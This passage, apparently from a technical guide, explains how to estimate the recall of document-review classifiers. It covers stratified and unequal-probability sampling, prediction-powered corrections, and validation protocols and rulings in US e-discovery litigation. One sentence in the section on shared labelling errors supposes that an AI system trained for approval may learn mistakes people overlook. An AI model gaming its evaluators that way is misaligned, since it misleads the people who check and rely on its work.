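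Proportional allocation is a safer choice for a reviewer who distrusts the scores. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives proportional and Neyman allocation from the same minimization problem. Proportional allocation minimizes a bound on the error that holds whatever the miss rates are. Neyman allocation minimizes the variance itself, but it requires knowing how much the outcomes vary within each stratum.

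A shared cause can even improve the estimate if the reviewer knows about it. Suppose the reviewer puts the 4,000 scans in their own stratum and reads 30 of them, which is enough because the scans are so alike. All 30 turn out to be relevant, so at least about 90% of the scans are misses. If the other 1,770 documents in the sample contain no misses, the rest of the discard set has at most about 300. The total is then roughly between 3,600 and 4,300 misses, whereas the simple random sample leaves a range of about 2,800 to 5,200.

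*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends stratifying comments by classifier score to measure how much rule-breaking content a platform's moderators miss. The estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is inaccurate or unfair to some groups of users, because a person makes the final judgement on every sampled comment.

The gain from Neyman allocation is often modest in practice. Tang and colleagues first reviewed a pilot sample to estimate the miss rate in five score strata, then switched to Neyman allocation for the remaining charts only if the pilot suggested a noticeable gain. In simulations where misses were strongly concentrated at high scores, this reduced the typical error by about 4%. In the breast cancer data it gave no consistent improvement. Even a perfect allocation, based on the true miss rates, would have reduced the variance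 there by a factor of only 1.08 to 1.24, compared with about 1.56 in the running example. A small pilot also yields too few misses to get close to the perfect allocation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) treats allocation as a sequential decision problem, in which the reviewer has to learn the spread within each stratum from the same documents used for the estimate.

### Unequal inclusion probabilities

Strata are a special case of a more general design, in which every document i has its own known inclusion probability πᵢ. With eᵢ equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of misses is

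Σ eᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sampled documents. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. It is unbiased because a document with an inclusion probability of 1% enters only one sample in a hundred but counts as 100 documents when it does. In the Neyman allocation above, each sampled near-threshold miss counts as about 39 documents and each low-score miss as about 145.

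*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a study of how much public money goes to research, used an elaborate design of this kind. Three language models voted on whether each payment was for research, based on its description, and their votes defined six strata. Within a stratum, a text's chance of selection was proportional to the amount of money, as in monetary-unit sampling. People read the texts for the 71 largest research grants and commitments in full.

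One problem is an inclusion probability of zero. If a reviewer trusts the scores so much that nobody reads any low-score documents, the reviewer will estimate no misses among them, even if all 4,000 are there. Weighting can't correct this, because the sample contains no low-score documents to weight. A very small probability causes a milder version of the problem. With only 100 draws from the 150,000 low-score documents, the reviewer would have a 7% chance of finding none of the 4,000 misses. Another problem is an inclusion probability that differs from the one the reviewer assumes. Tang and colleagues reran their simulations with patients who had the disease slightly more likely to be reviewed than others in the same stratum, with an odds ratio of 1.2. The estimates of recall became too low on average, and fewer intervals contained the true value.

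Unequal probabilities also make intervals harder to calculate. The variance depends on the chance that each pair of documents enters the sample together, and Webber warns that the usual intervals for such designs rely on normal approximations, which still work poorly when the sample contains no misses.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A reviewer can use the scores in the estimate itself instead of using them to choose which documents to read. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 article by Tenenbein, who estimated a proportion by applying a cheap but fallible classifier to a large sample and an exact one to part of that sample. He also worked out the best size for the sample and for the part classified exactly.

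Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version for machine learning. To estimate the average of some label, such as "relevant" = 1 and "not relevant" = 0, they take

(average prediction over all items) + (average of label − prediction over the human-labelled sample).

The correction on the right removes the bias caused by the machine's errors. If the predictions are good, most differences between labels and predictions are zero, so the estimate also varies less than a plain sample average.

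Suppose a reviewer wants to estimate how many of the 200,000 documents in the running example are relevant, and reads a random 2,000. Scaling up the share of relevant documents in the sample gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1,340 documents. The reviewer can instead start from the classifier's count of 20,000 and correct it using the errors in the sample. The sample contains about 40 false alarms and 40 misses, which roughly cancel out, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 890. A plain sample would need 4,500 documents to be as precise. This holds whether or not the 4,000 misses share a cause, because the correction is an ordinary average over a random sample.

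The gain is much smaller for recall. When people have read all the marked documents, only the number of misses is unknown. The classifier labels every document in the discard set "not relevant", so the correction is just the plain estimate of elusion. Graded scores can help a little. If the scores correctly predict a 10% chance of relevance for the near-threshold documents and 0.67% for the others, the standard deviation of the estimated misses falls from 625 to 608, the same as with proportional allocation. The reduction is small because even a correct probability doesn't show which documents are relevant. If all 4,000 misses are instead in the low-score stratum, the standard deviation rises to about 650.

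Bad predictions can make the confidence interval wider than it would be without them. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the predictions by a factor λ, chosen from the data. If the predictions are useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate becomes the plain sample average.

The basic theory behind prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items are independent draws from the same distribution, though Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend it to fixed collections. A reviewer who draws the labelled documents at random from a fixed list can rely on that random draw instead, and survey statisticians have long known the basic estimator as the difference estimator. The theory also assumes that nobody used the labelled sample to train the model. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) relaxes this assumption for cases where no trained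 model is available. Its method uses the labelled data both to train a model and to correct its predictions, and the results are more stable than those from setting aside part of the labels for training.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a similar method for social scientists, who often have language models label texts and then study how the labels relate to other facts. They call it design-based supervised learning. It gives every document a corrected label,

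ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − gᵢ),

where gᵢ is the predicted label, yᵢ the human one, πᵢ the inclusion probability, and Rᵢ equals 1 if a person labelled the document and 0 if not. Suppose a document is relevant, its prediction is 0.1, and it had a 1% chance of selection. If nobody read it, its corrected label is 0.1. If somebody did, it is 0.1 + 100 × 0.9 = 90.1. The average over the lottery is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 90.1 = 1, which is the true label. A single corrected label is useless, but sums and regressions of them are approximately unbiased in large samples. To estimate recall, a reviewer can add up the corrected labels of the marked documents and divide by the sum for all documents.

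The predictions may come from another model that combines the machine's labels with other information. Egami and colleagues train this model on part of the human-labelled documents and apply it to the rest, rotating the parts so that no document's own label influences its prediction.

Design-based supervised learning was tested on 17 text-labelling tasks, each time with 100 human labels. On a task about misinformation, a language model was right 77.6% of the time, but estimates of how common each class was, based on its labels alone, were off by nine percentage points, and fewer than 1% of their confidence intervals contained the true value. Design-based supervised learning removed the bias, and 96% of its intervals contained the true value. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a task about toxic language, where the model was right only 57% of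 the time, the corrected estimate was still unbiased, but its typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 for the human labels alone. Today's models would do better on such tasks, which would reduce the typical error further, but the corrected estimate is unbiased however accurate the model is.

The method requires the analyst to know every inclusion probability, and none can be zero or very close to it. The collection must also be complete before sampling starts, and the human labels must be accurate. The inclusion probabilities can be unequal. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used the method to check software that redacts names, race and similar details from documents for race-blind charging decisions. Each short document had a 3.8% chance of human review and each long one a 0.7% chance, so a reviewed long document counted about five times as much as a reviewed short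 one.

### How many human labels

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this approach into a plan for the size of a study. A language model rates all N items, and people rate a random part of them with known probabilities. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would be enough without a language model, and R² the share of the variance in human ratings that the model's ratings explain. If every item has the same chance of human review, Kim's variance formula gives the number of human ratings needed as

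n = N / {1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²)}.

With n* = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.7, 65 human ratings are needed instead of 200. Having the model rate more items helps less and less, because n can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. The language model can be useful without agreeing closely with people, but it saves few human ratings if it explains little of the variation in them. For n* = 100 and R² = 0.1, doubling the number of machine ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed only from 95 to 92.

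Kim also considers different sampling rates for different kinds of item. Suppose R² is 0.8 for 500 items and 0.3 for another 500, and n* is 200. The design with the fewest human ratings uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. A design that has people rate mostly items on which the model is already reliable needs 195 ratings to do as well. But in Kim's examples, the best division needed at most about 13% fewer ratings than a single sampling rate for all items, and barely 2% fewer when the two values of R² were 0.6 and 0.3.

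The reviewer has to estimate R² from a pilot study. If the estimate is too high, the main study will have too few human ratings and a wider margin of error than planned, so Kim suggests using a deliberately low value. The design also treats the human ratings as correct and doesn't account for errors in them, which matters especially if people and the model make the same errors.

Kim's formula includes the variance that arises if the N items are themselves a sample from a larger population. A fixed discard set has no such variance, so the required number of human labels is about (1 − R²) times what a simple random sample would need. In the running example, the two score levels explain only about 6% of the variation in relevance within the discard set, so a reviewer would still have to read about 1,700 discarded documents instead of 1,800.

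## Validation of document review in litigation

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The side that receives the demand searches its own files, and the other side can't see what the search missed. Estimating recall is one way to show that the search was good enough.

The law sets no minimum recall for document review. Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure entitles a party to documents that are relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh six factors, including the amount of money at stake, the parties' resources, and whether the burden of a search outweighs its likely benefit. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer who signs a response certifies that the response is not unreasonable given the needs of the case. A judge may therefore accept lower recall in a routine employment dispute than in a large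 patent case, and the rules don't require a perfect search in either.

Review is the main expense in producing electronic documents. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2012 RAND survey in which it made up about 73% of the cost. In one case they mention, handling 322,524 documents cost almost $792,000.

### How lawyers use classifiers

Lawyers call the use of classifiers in document review technology-assisted review, or TAR. In the oldest workflow, TAR 1, they train the classifier once. Experts label a training set, and the software learns to predict their decisions. The experts also label a random control set, which is kept out of the training and used to test the predictions. When the predictions are good enough, the software scores every document, and people read those above a cut-off. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first court decision to approve such a system, gives an example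 in which the documents scoring above 50 out of 100 make up 20% of the collection but include 97% of the relevant documents. A team that has used the control set to decide when to stop training usually draws a fresh random sample for the final check.

In the second workflow, TAR 2, training continues throughout the review. The software ranks the documents, people read those at the top, and their decisions are used to retrain the software and rank the rest again. The review ends when few relevant documents are turning up. The team may draw a random sample at the start to estimate prevalence, and at the end it samples the documents that nobody has read. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend sampling low-ranked documents during the review. Otherwise, if the software ranks the scanned forms of the running example near the bottom from the start, nobody will read one, and retraining will not correct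 their ranking.

In the newest workflow, a lawyer writes a prompt describing what is relevant, and a language model classifies each document. The team revises the prompt on a small set of documents, then tests it on a random sample of the whole collection before paying for the full run. Ahmadia and colleagues consider a sample of about 1,000 documents typically enough if relevant documents aren't too rare. At 10% prevalence, such a sample contains about 100 relevant documents, so a recall estimate of 80% has a margin of about plus or minus eight points. At 2% prevalence, it contains about 20, and the margin is more than twice as wide. The team should usually draw another sample at the end, because people may have added documents or overruled the model since the first test.

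Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, tested a commercial language-model tool on 1,600 documents from a real legal matter. The tool achieved 89% recall and 85% precision, though results varied by document type. These results are encouraging, but each new case still needs its own validation sample.

### An end-of-review validation

Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review software vendor Relativity, set out a standard procedure. They illustrate it with an invented collection of a million documents. People read 200,000 of them, a continuously trained classifier handles 300,000, and a language model classifies 500,000.

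1. The team defines the population as all million documents, whichever method handled them.
2. It draws a simple random sample of 1,600. Because it expects a prevalence of 25%, it expects about 400 relevant documents in the sample.
3. Senior lawyers who took no part in the review judge each document without seeing the earlier decision.
4. The lawyers then look at the earlier decisions and reconsider any document on which they disagreed. They log every change of mind.
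5. The team calculates the error rates. The review had marked 448 of the sampled documents as relevant, and the lawyers agree on 350 of them. They also find 50 relevant documents among the other 1,152. Precision is 78%, elusion is 4.3%, and recall is 350 ÷ 400, or 87.5%, with a margin of 3.3 points.
6. The team compares these figures with the targets it wrote down before the review. If they fall short, it does more work on the review and validates again.

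The log in step 4 is important because the lawyers reconsider only disagreements, so every change of mind makes the review look better.

Overall recall can also hide one method's poor performance. If half of the 400 relevant documents went to the language model and all 50 misses were among them, the model's recall would be only 75%. Ahmadia and colleagues treat separate checks of each method as optional, but the team can at least see which method missed each of the 50 documents.

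The procedure works well in this example because relevant documents are common. The article's earlier case, with 5% elusion but 55% recall, shows that a low elusion rate can be badly misleading. Another of its examples shows that recall can be very uncertain when few documents are relevant. An initial sample suggests that 2% of 500,000 documents, or 10,000, are relevant. The review marks 8,500 documents as relevant. The team reads 1,500 of the other 491,500 and finds ten relevant ones, so it estimates about 3,290 misses, with a range of 1,720 to 5,900. Subtracting the misses from 10,000 leaves about 6,710 relevant documents found, a recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%.

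Even this interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 10,000 were known exactly. The article calls it "the known richness estimate", but it came from a sample and so has sampling error. If that sample also had 1,500 documents, 30 of them relevant, the true total could plausibly be from about 6,800 to 14,300. Allowing for that error would widen the recall interval to about 33–84%.

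The team could estimate recall much more precisely by reading the 8,500 marked documents. Suppose it confirmed that 6,710 of them were relevant, as the other figures imply. Recall would then be 6,710 divided by the sum of 6,710 and the number of misses, and the same 1,500 discarded documents would give an interval for recall of about 53% to 80%.

### The elusion test

Many teams sample only the documents that the process discarded. Lawyers call these documents the null set and the check an elusion test. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the null set at the end of the review. The parties disagreed over whether the plaintiffs first had to point to gaps in the documents they had received.

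The elusion test estimates how much more reading it would take to find another relevant document, which bears directly on whether more review is proportionate. If elusion is 0.5%, a reader who picks discarded documents at random will find about one relevant document in every 200.

The problem arises when a team uses the result to estimate recall. In a continuous review, the usual formula divides the number of documents that reviewers marked relevant by that number plus the estimated number of relevant documents left unread. This assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, shows what can go wrong, using the invented collection of five million documents in the table. Its author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs in several of the cases discussed below.

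| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked as relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| People marked as not relevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last sample and gives a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. Almost all of the difference comes from the middle group. Correcting only the first group's count would reduce recall from 76% to 74%.

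The example is extreme, because people wrongly rejected 40% of the documents in the middle group, but Forrest also cites real comparisons. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, including Grossman and Cormack, published one in 2024, using 169,000 documents from a legal review. In five instances, the elusion method estimated recall at 94%, 89%, 40%, 67% and 91%, while samples that included the documents people had read gave 65%, 69%, 24%, 42% and 55%. In another study, published by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026, the elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert who judged a random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. This figure was lower mainly because the first reviewers had rejected relevant documents.

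A random elusion sample measures elusion among the unread documents, but a party that wants to claim a level of recall for the whole review must also sample the documents that people read and rejected. An elusion sample that contains no relevant documents justifies only an upper bound on elusion, not a claim of 100% recall.

### Why repeated testing biases recall

A continuous review has no natural end, so someone has to decide when to stop. A common method is to estimate recall after every batch and stop as soon as the estimate reaches the target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that this method tends to stop too early. Each estimate is sometimes too high by chance, and repeating the estimate after every batch makes it more likely that one will reach the target before recall does.

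Suppose the target recall is 80% and the team has a random sample that contains 30 relevant documents. The main reviewers don't know which documents these are. They stop when they have found 24 of the 30, because estimated recall is then 80%. If all the relevant documents in the collection are lined up in the order in which the review would find them, the 30 sampled ones divide the line into 31 stretches of equal average length. The 24th is on average 24/31 of the way along, so the review stops at an average recall of 77%.

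The larger problem is that the reviewers have about a 61% chance of stopping before they have found 80% of the relevant documents. This happens if at least 24 of the 30 sampled relevant documents lie in the first 80% of the line. Each has about an 80% chance of lying there, so the probability follows from the binomial distribution. Lewis and colleagues propose one rule that corrects average recall. In this example, it requires finding 25 of the 30 and raises average recall to 81%, but the review would still fall short about 43% of the time.

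Their stricter rule treats the problem as one of estimating a quantile, here the point in the line where recall reaches 80%. Before the review starts, the team calculates how many of its r sampled relevant documents it must find. For a recall target t and 95% confidence, this is the smallest j for which

Σ C(r, k) tᵏ(1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95,

where k runs from 0 to j − 1. The left side is the probability that fewer than j of the sampled documents lie in the first part of the line, up to the target. With r = 30 and t = 0.8, j is 28, because there is only a 4.4% chance that 28 or more lie there. If the reviewers stop when they find the 28th, they can be at least 95% confident of having reached 80% recall.

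The team can check its progress as often as it likes, because the target of 28 is fixed in advance and the 5% risk covers the whole review. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the software ranks documents or whether its errors share a cause. In the concentrated version of the running example, about six of the 30 sampled documents would be scanned forms. The reviewers could find the other 24 without reading any scans, but they would still have to find at least four of the scans before stopping.

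A larger sample lets the review stop sooner. The table gives the number of documents to find for 80% recall with 95% confidence. The last column follows from the same reasoning about equal stretches.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number to find before stopping | Average recall at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The last relevant documents are usually the hardest to find, so high recall can make a review expensive. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of news stories on nine topics, with 100 random samples of each size. On one topic, the most expensive review based on a sample with 14 relevant documents cost 14 times as much as the most expensive one based on a sample with 30. But the smallest sample was cheapest for a very rare topic, where people had to read about 410 documents to find each relevant one for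 the sample.

Repeated elusion tests have the same bias. Suppose a team stops when a sample of 300 unread documents contains no relevant ones, and otherwise reviews more documents and draws a new sample. If elusion is 1%, each sample has about a 5% chance of containing no relevant documents. If elusion hardly changes between attempts, the chance of at least one such sample in ten attempts is about 40%. The rule of three applies to a single sample chosen in advance, so it can't be used on the first clean sample in a series.

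### Stopping without a random sample

Finding enough relevant documents for a sample can be expensive, so many teams decide when to stop using heuristic rules that need only the documents they have already read. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) compare several in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*. The simplest stops the review after a fixed number of rounds, and another stops it when recent batches contain few relevant documents. If 2% of a batch is relevant, finding the next relevant document takes reading about 50 more, and a lawyer can argue that continuing would be disproportionate.

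The knee method uses the bend in the graph of relevant documents found against documents read to decide when to stop a review. Once reviewers have read at least 1,000 documents and found at least 150 relevant ones, they stop if the graph was at least six times as steep before the bend as after it. If they have found fewer relevant documents, the bend must be sharper. The method's designers aimed for 70% recall, and Yang and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to adapt it to other targets.

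One rule owes its form to a habit among lawyers. A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within two points with 95% confidence, and the number became so familiar that a heuristic uses it. The review stops after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 times the number of relevant ones found. Even as a sample size, 2,399 is less reassuring than it sounds. In the running example, an error of two points in elusion would change recall by 18 points. (The actual margin would be about 0.6 points, because elusion there is far below 50%.)

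Yang and colleagues propose a rule that estimates recall from the classifier's predicted probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the documents people have read and divides by the sum for all documents. In their experiments, the rule came close to a range of recall targets at lower cost than existing heuristics. But this is model-based inference, so it works only if the probabilities are accurate. If the classifier gives each of the 4,000 scanned forms a 0.1% chance of being relevant, the rule counts them as four relevant documents, however many are actually relevant.

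With any of these heuristics, a team can conclude that no relevant documents remain when the classifier has only failed to find them. If the classifier ranks the scans near the bottom, the batches stop turning up relevant documents and the graph flattens, just as they would if the scans didn't exist. A heuristic can help a team decide when to draw a validation sample, but it can't replace the sample.

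### What courts have ordered

In *Da Silva Moore*, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved computer-assisted review for appropriate cases if lawyers design a proper process with quality control. The opinion quotes his earlier remark that he might be less interested in the science behind the "black box" than in whether it had produced "responsive documents with reasonably high recall and high precision". He also thought a court probably could not approve a stopping point until the team had trained the software and checked its results. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he called it "black letter law" that courts would let a party use technology-assisted review (TAR) on its own documents. A later order in that case set out a validation protocol for both sides.

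The most influential protocol comes from Maura Grossman's 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, which she wrote as special master (an expert the court appoints to manage part of a case). The protocol divides the reviewed collection into three groups and requires a random sample from each.

| Group | Sample size |
|---|---|
| Documents that the review identified as relevant | 500 |
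| Documents that a person marked as not relevant | 500 |
| Documents that the classifier excluded from human review | 2,000 |

The order also requires a party that uses no classifier to check 3,000 documents, 500 from the first group and 2,500 from the second, so human review isn't assumed to be correct. An expert on the case judges all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The party then scales up each sample to estimate recall, as in Forrest's example, which copies these sample sizes. The party also gives the other side copies of the relevant documents that the review missed, except privileged ones.

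According to the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of" an adequate review. A lower figure may be acceptable and a higher one inadequate, depending on whether the missed documents are new and material or marginal and duplicative. If the samples suggest that many important documents remain, the party must continue the review and may have to repeat the validation.

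The order calls for a point estimate of recall but no confidence interval, which is a weakness. Suppose a review finds 40,000 relevant documents, reviewers wrongly reject none, and the sample of 2,000 from four million unread documents contains five relevant ones. Estimated recall is 80%, at the top of the order's range. But each of those five represents 2,000 documents, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 63% to 93%.

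*BCBSM v. Walgreen*, a dispute between health insurers and a pharmacy chain over drug prices, put more emphasis on materiality. The insurers had trained a TAR model and applied it to nearly three million documents, and Walgreens complained about what they had produced. According to eDiscovery Today's *Preliminary Diagnostic Protocol Devised by Special Master to Assess Plaintiff Productions* (2023), the insurers preferred parts of the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, while Walgreens preferred parts of the *Rio Tinto* one and wanted answers to some preliminary questions first. Grossman, again the special master, was reluctant to ask questions that might expose the lawyers' confidential work. She chose a validation exercise similar to the one in *Broiler Chicken*, along with questions about the insurers' prevalence estimates.

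Grossman's protocol included a validation worksheet to estimate how many relevant documents the review had found and missed, and how material they were, and to suggest where any problem came from. The message delivering the completed worksheet lists summary tables and comparisons of the estimated number and prevalence of relevant documents. eDiscovery Today's *Remediation Protocol Devised by Special Master to Supplement Plaintiff Productions* (2024) reports that Grossman ordered a search for more documents in January 2024, including the files of 13 additional people. According to the lawyers Boehning and Toal, the court imposed sanctions that shifted legal fees in September 2025, once the extent of the deficiencies was clear.

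Other courts have rejected validation by elusion sample alone. Forrest reports that the court in the Uber sexual assault litigation required samples of the same sizes from the same three groups as in *Broiler Chicken*. In *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* (April 2025), Magistrate Judge Singh said she was reluctant to impose the other side's metrics on the party doing the search, but she worried that the defendant's method would lead to "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" and ordered the *Broiler Chicken* method.

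In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (July 2026), by contrast, the court refused to make a party disclose such figures. LinkedIn used a language-model tool from Relativity to make final decisions about relevance, and people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, the error rate, and the number of people checking the model. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, report that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler called this "discovery on discovery", which courts allow only when there is evidence of a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the target population, 204,444 documents. An earlier order in the case required LinkedIn to disclose that it would use TAR, but not how well the tool worked.

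This is difficult for the plaintiffs, because an elusion estimate is one of the things that could reveal a deficiency. The two rulings can be reconciled, because the parties in *Insulin Pricing* had agreed that there must be a validation process and disagreed about its design. A party that wants to see recall figures should therefore negotiate for them before the review begins. Otherwise it has to find gaps in the documents it receives. Forrest suggests using AI to look for missing date ranges, missing reports that other documents mention, and documents that a third party has produced but the defendant has not. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), running one additional search term on the null set was enough to raise doubts about an elusion test.

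### Search terms before the review

Teams often use search terms to reduce the collection before they apply a classifier. Validation then usually covers only the documents that contain a search term. The *Broiler Chicken* order defines its collection as the documents that remain after this culling, and it assumes that someone has already established that the collection is adequate. The *Insulin Pricing* order requires samples from the full set of documents in the TAR process, which may not include everything the party collected.

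Suppose the 200,000 documents in the running example are what a keyword search kept from a million. The other 800,000 include 10,000 relevant documents that contain none of the keywords. The classifier still finds 16,000 of the 20,000 relevant documents it sees, so its recall is 80%. But it finds only 16,000 of the 30,000 relevant documents in the original collection, or 53%. The general formula is

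overall recall = recall of the search terms × recall of the review among the documents they kept.

Here the search terms have a recall of 67% and the classifier has a recall of 80%, so together they find 53% of the relevant documents. In Forrest's more extreme example, search terms with 50% recall and a classifier with 70% recall find only 35%. In Blair and Maron's experiment, lawyers greatly overestimated how much their searches had found, which is a reason to doubt anyone's confidence in a list of keywords.

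The remedy is to sample the excluded documents too. A random 2,000 of the 800,000 would contain about 25 relevant ones. If the other counts were exact, this would place overall recall between about 46% and 60%, which is precise enough to show that the search terms are a serious problem. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023) has an appendix on validating exclusions, with quantitative and qualitative checks of search terms.

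In *Schulte*, Judge Beeler allowed LinkedIn to cull documents with search strings before running the tool. LinkedIn had proposed 25 strings, and the plaintiffs had never argued that they were too narrow. Running the tool on everything would have meant processing several terabytes from 19 employees, so she told the parties to discuss better search strings instead. This is a reasonable way to limit costs, but a recall figure for the remaining documents would not account for relevant documents that the strings had excluded. The *Broiler Chicken* order offered a partial alternative by letting a party ask its opponent not to apply search terms to the email of a limited number of people.

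### Whether recall should decide

Lawyers have disagreed about what role recall should play since the early years of TAR. In 2013, Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks argued that a lawyer could use recall and validation statistics to meet the duty under Rule 26(g). The lawyer would first decide what recall and precision a reasonable search requires, given what alternatives such as keywords or manual review could achieve, and then use a statistical sample to check whether the search met that standard. In a 2014 reply, Grossman and Cormack questioned how useful recall is for judging whether discovery has succeeded.

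The case for recall is that it measures how much of the relevant material the search found, which is what the requesting party most needs to know. Without a recall estimate, a court has to rely on the searchers' own account of how careful they were. With an agreed recall target, the searching party also knows when it may stop.

If recall is estimated at 67% but could be as low as 41% or as high as 83%, the estimate can't settle whether a review met a 75% target. Recall also gives every relevant document the same weight, whether it is a duplicate newsletter or a decisive email. And a single recall figure may cover several requests, which can hide a failure on one of them. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, warn that a model trained on two requests at once may learn mostly about the one with more relevant documents. If the first request has 9,000 relevant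 documents and the second has 1,000, a review that finds 8,500 of the first and none of the second has 85% recall. This could happen by accident, but Guha and colleagues also worry that a party could exploit it.

Grossman's later orders suggest a compromise in which the court considers both recall and the missed documents. This is better than a fixed threshold because the court can see patterns in the missed documents, such as the scanned forms or a request whose documents the classifier missed. The court is much less likely to discover a few decisive documents this way, because a random sample will usually contain none of them.

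## Reference labels that share the classifier's mistakes

A person labels each sampled document as relevant or irrelevant, and that reference label can be wrong. The sample therefore measures how often the classifier's decisions differ from the labels, not how often they are wrong. If the classifier discards a relevant document and the labeller also judges it irrelevant, the decision counts as correct. The estimate misses shared errors like this, and a larger sample doesn't help, because the labeller will make the same kinds of mistakes on the extra documents.

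### Two fallible reviewers

Suppose people have confirmed the 16,000 relevant documents that the classifier found in the running example. Only the number of relevant documents among the 180,000 it discarded is uncertain. The true number is 4,000, so recall is 80%.

A hasty reviewer recognizes 80% of relevant documents and wrongly flags 2% of irrelevant ones, whatever the classifier decided. After reading the whole discard set, this reviewer would report

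0.80 × 4,000 + 0.02 × 176,000 = 3,200 + 3,520 = 6,720

misses, and recall would look like 16,000 ÷ 22,720, or 70%. More than half of the reported misses are false alarms, because irrelevant documents outnumber relevant ones by 44 to 1 in the discard set. The distortion is worse when relevant documents are rarer. If the collection had only 2,000 relevant documents and the classifier had missed 400 of them, the same reviewer would make its recall look like 27% instead of 80%.

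A different reviewer reads only the text that the software extracted, not the page images. In the concentrated version of the example, all 4,000 misses are scanned forms with little or no extracted text. This reviewer recognizes a quarter of them, or 1,000, but makes no other mistakes. Recall would then appear to be 16,000 ÷ 17,000, or 94%.

| Reviewer | Accuracy on all 200,000 documents | Misses reported | Apparent recall |
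|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 4,000 | 80% |
| Hasty | 96.2% | 6,720 | 70% |
| Text-only | 98.5% | 1,000 | 94% |

The text-only reviewer makes fewer than half as many errors as the hasty one but distorts the recall estimate more, and pushes it upward, so a bad search looks good. A labeller's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the estimate is right, because the labeller also has to be accurate on the documents the classifier got wrong.

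With a random sample of 1,800 discarded documents, the text-only reviewer would find about ten misses, and the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 90% to 97%. With 18,000 documents, the interval would narrow to about 93% to 95%. Neither interval contains the true recall of 80%, because a confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error.

Shared mistakes can have many causes besides bad scans. The labeller and the classifier may use the same flawed definition of relevance, or neither may recognize a company's code names. A classifier trained on one lawyer's decisions can repeat that lawyer's mistakes, which won't count as errors if the same lawyer labels the sample. An AI system trained to win people's approval may learn to make mistakes that people overlook.

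### How often people miss relevant documents

Human reviewers miss many relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used data from the 2009 TREC Legal Track to compare two software-assisted teams with the track's official human assessors. They concluded that the teams' results were better than the assessors could have achieved by reading the entire collection. Ahmadia and colleagues quote their finding that the assessors missed between 20% and 75% of all relevant documents. The hasty reviewer's 20% miss rate is at the low end of that range.

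Ahmadia and colleagues also cite *Beyond the Bar*, in which Omrani, Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a team of contract lawyers during a real lawsuit. The lawyers had already reviewed about 118,500 documents. GPT-4 classified a random sample of them, using a prompt based on the original version of the lawyers' written instructions. Senior lawyers on the case then labelled 547 documents, drawn at random from groups defined by the contract lawyers' and GPT-4's decisions, and the study treated these labels as correct.

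| Reviewer | Estimated recall | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% |

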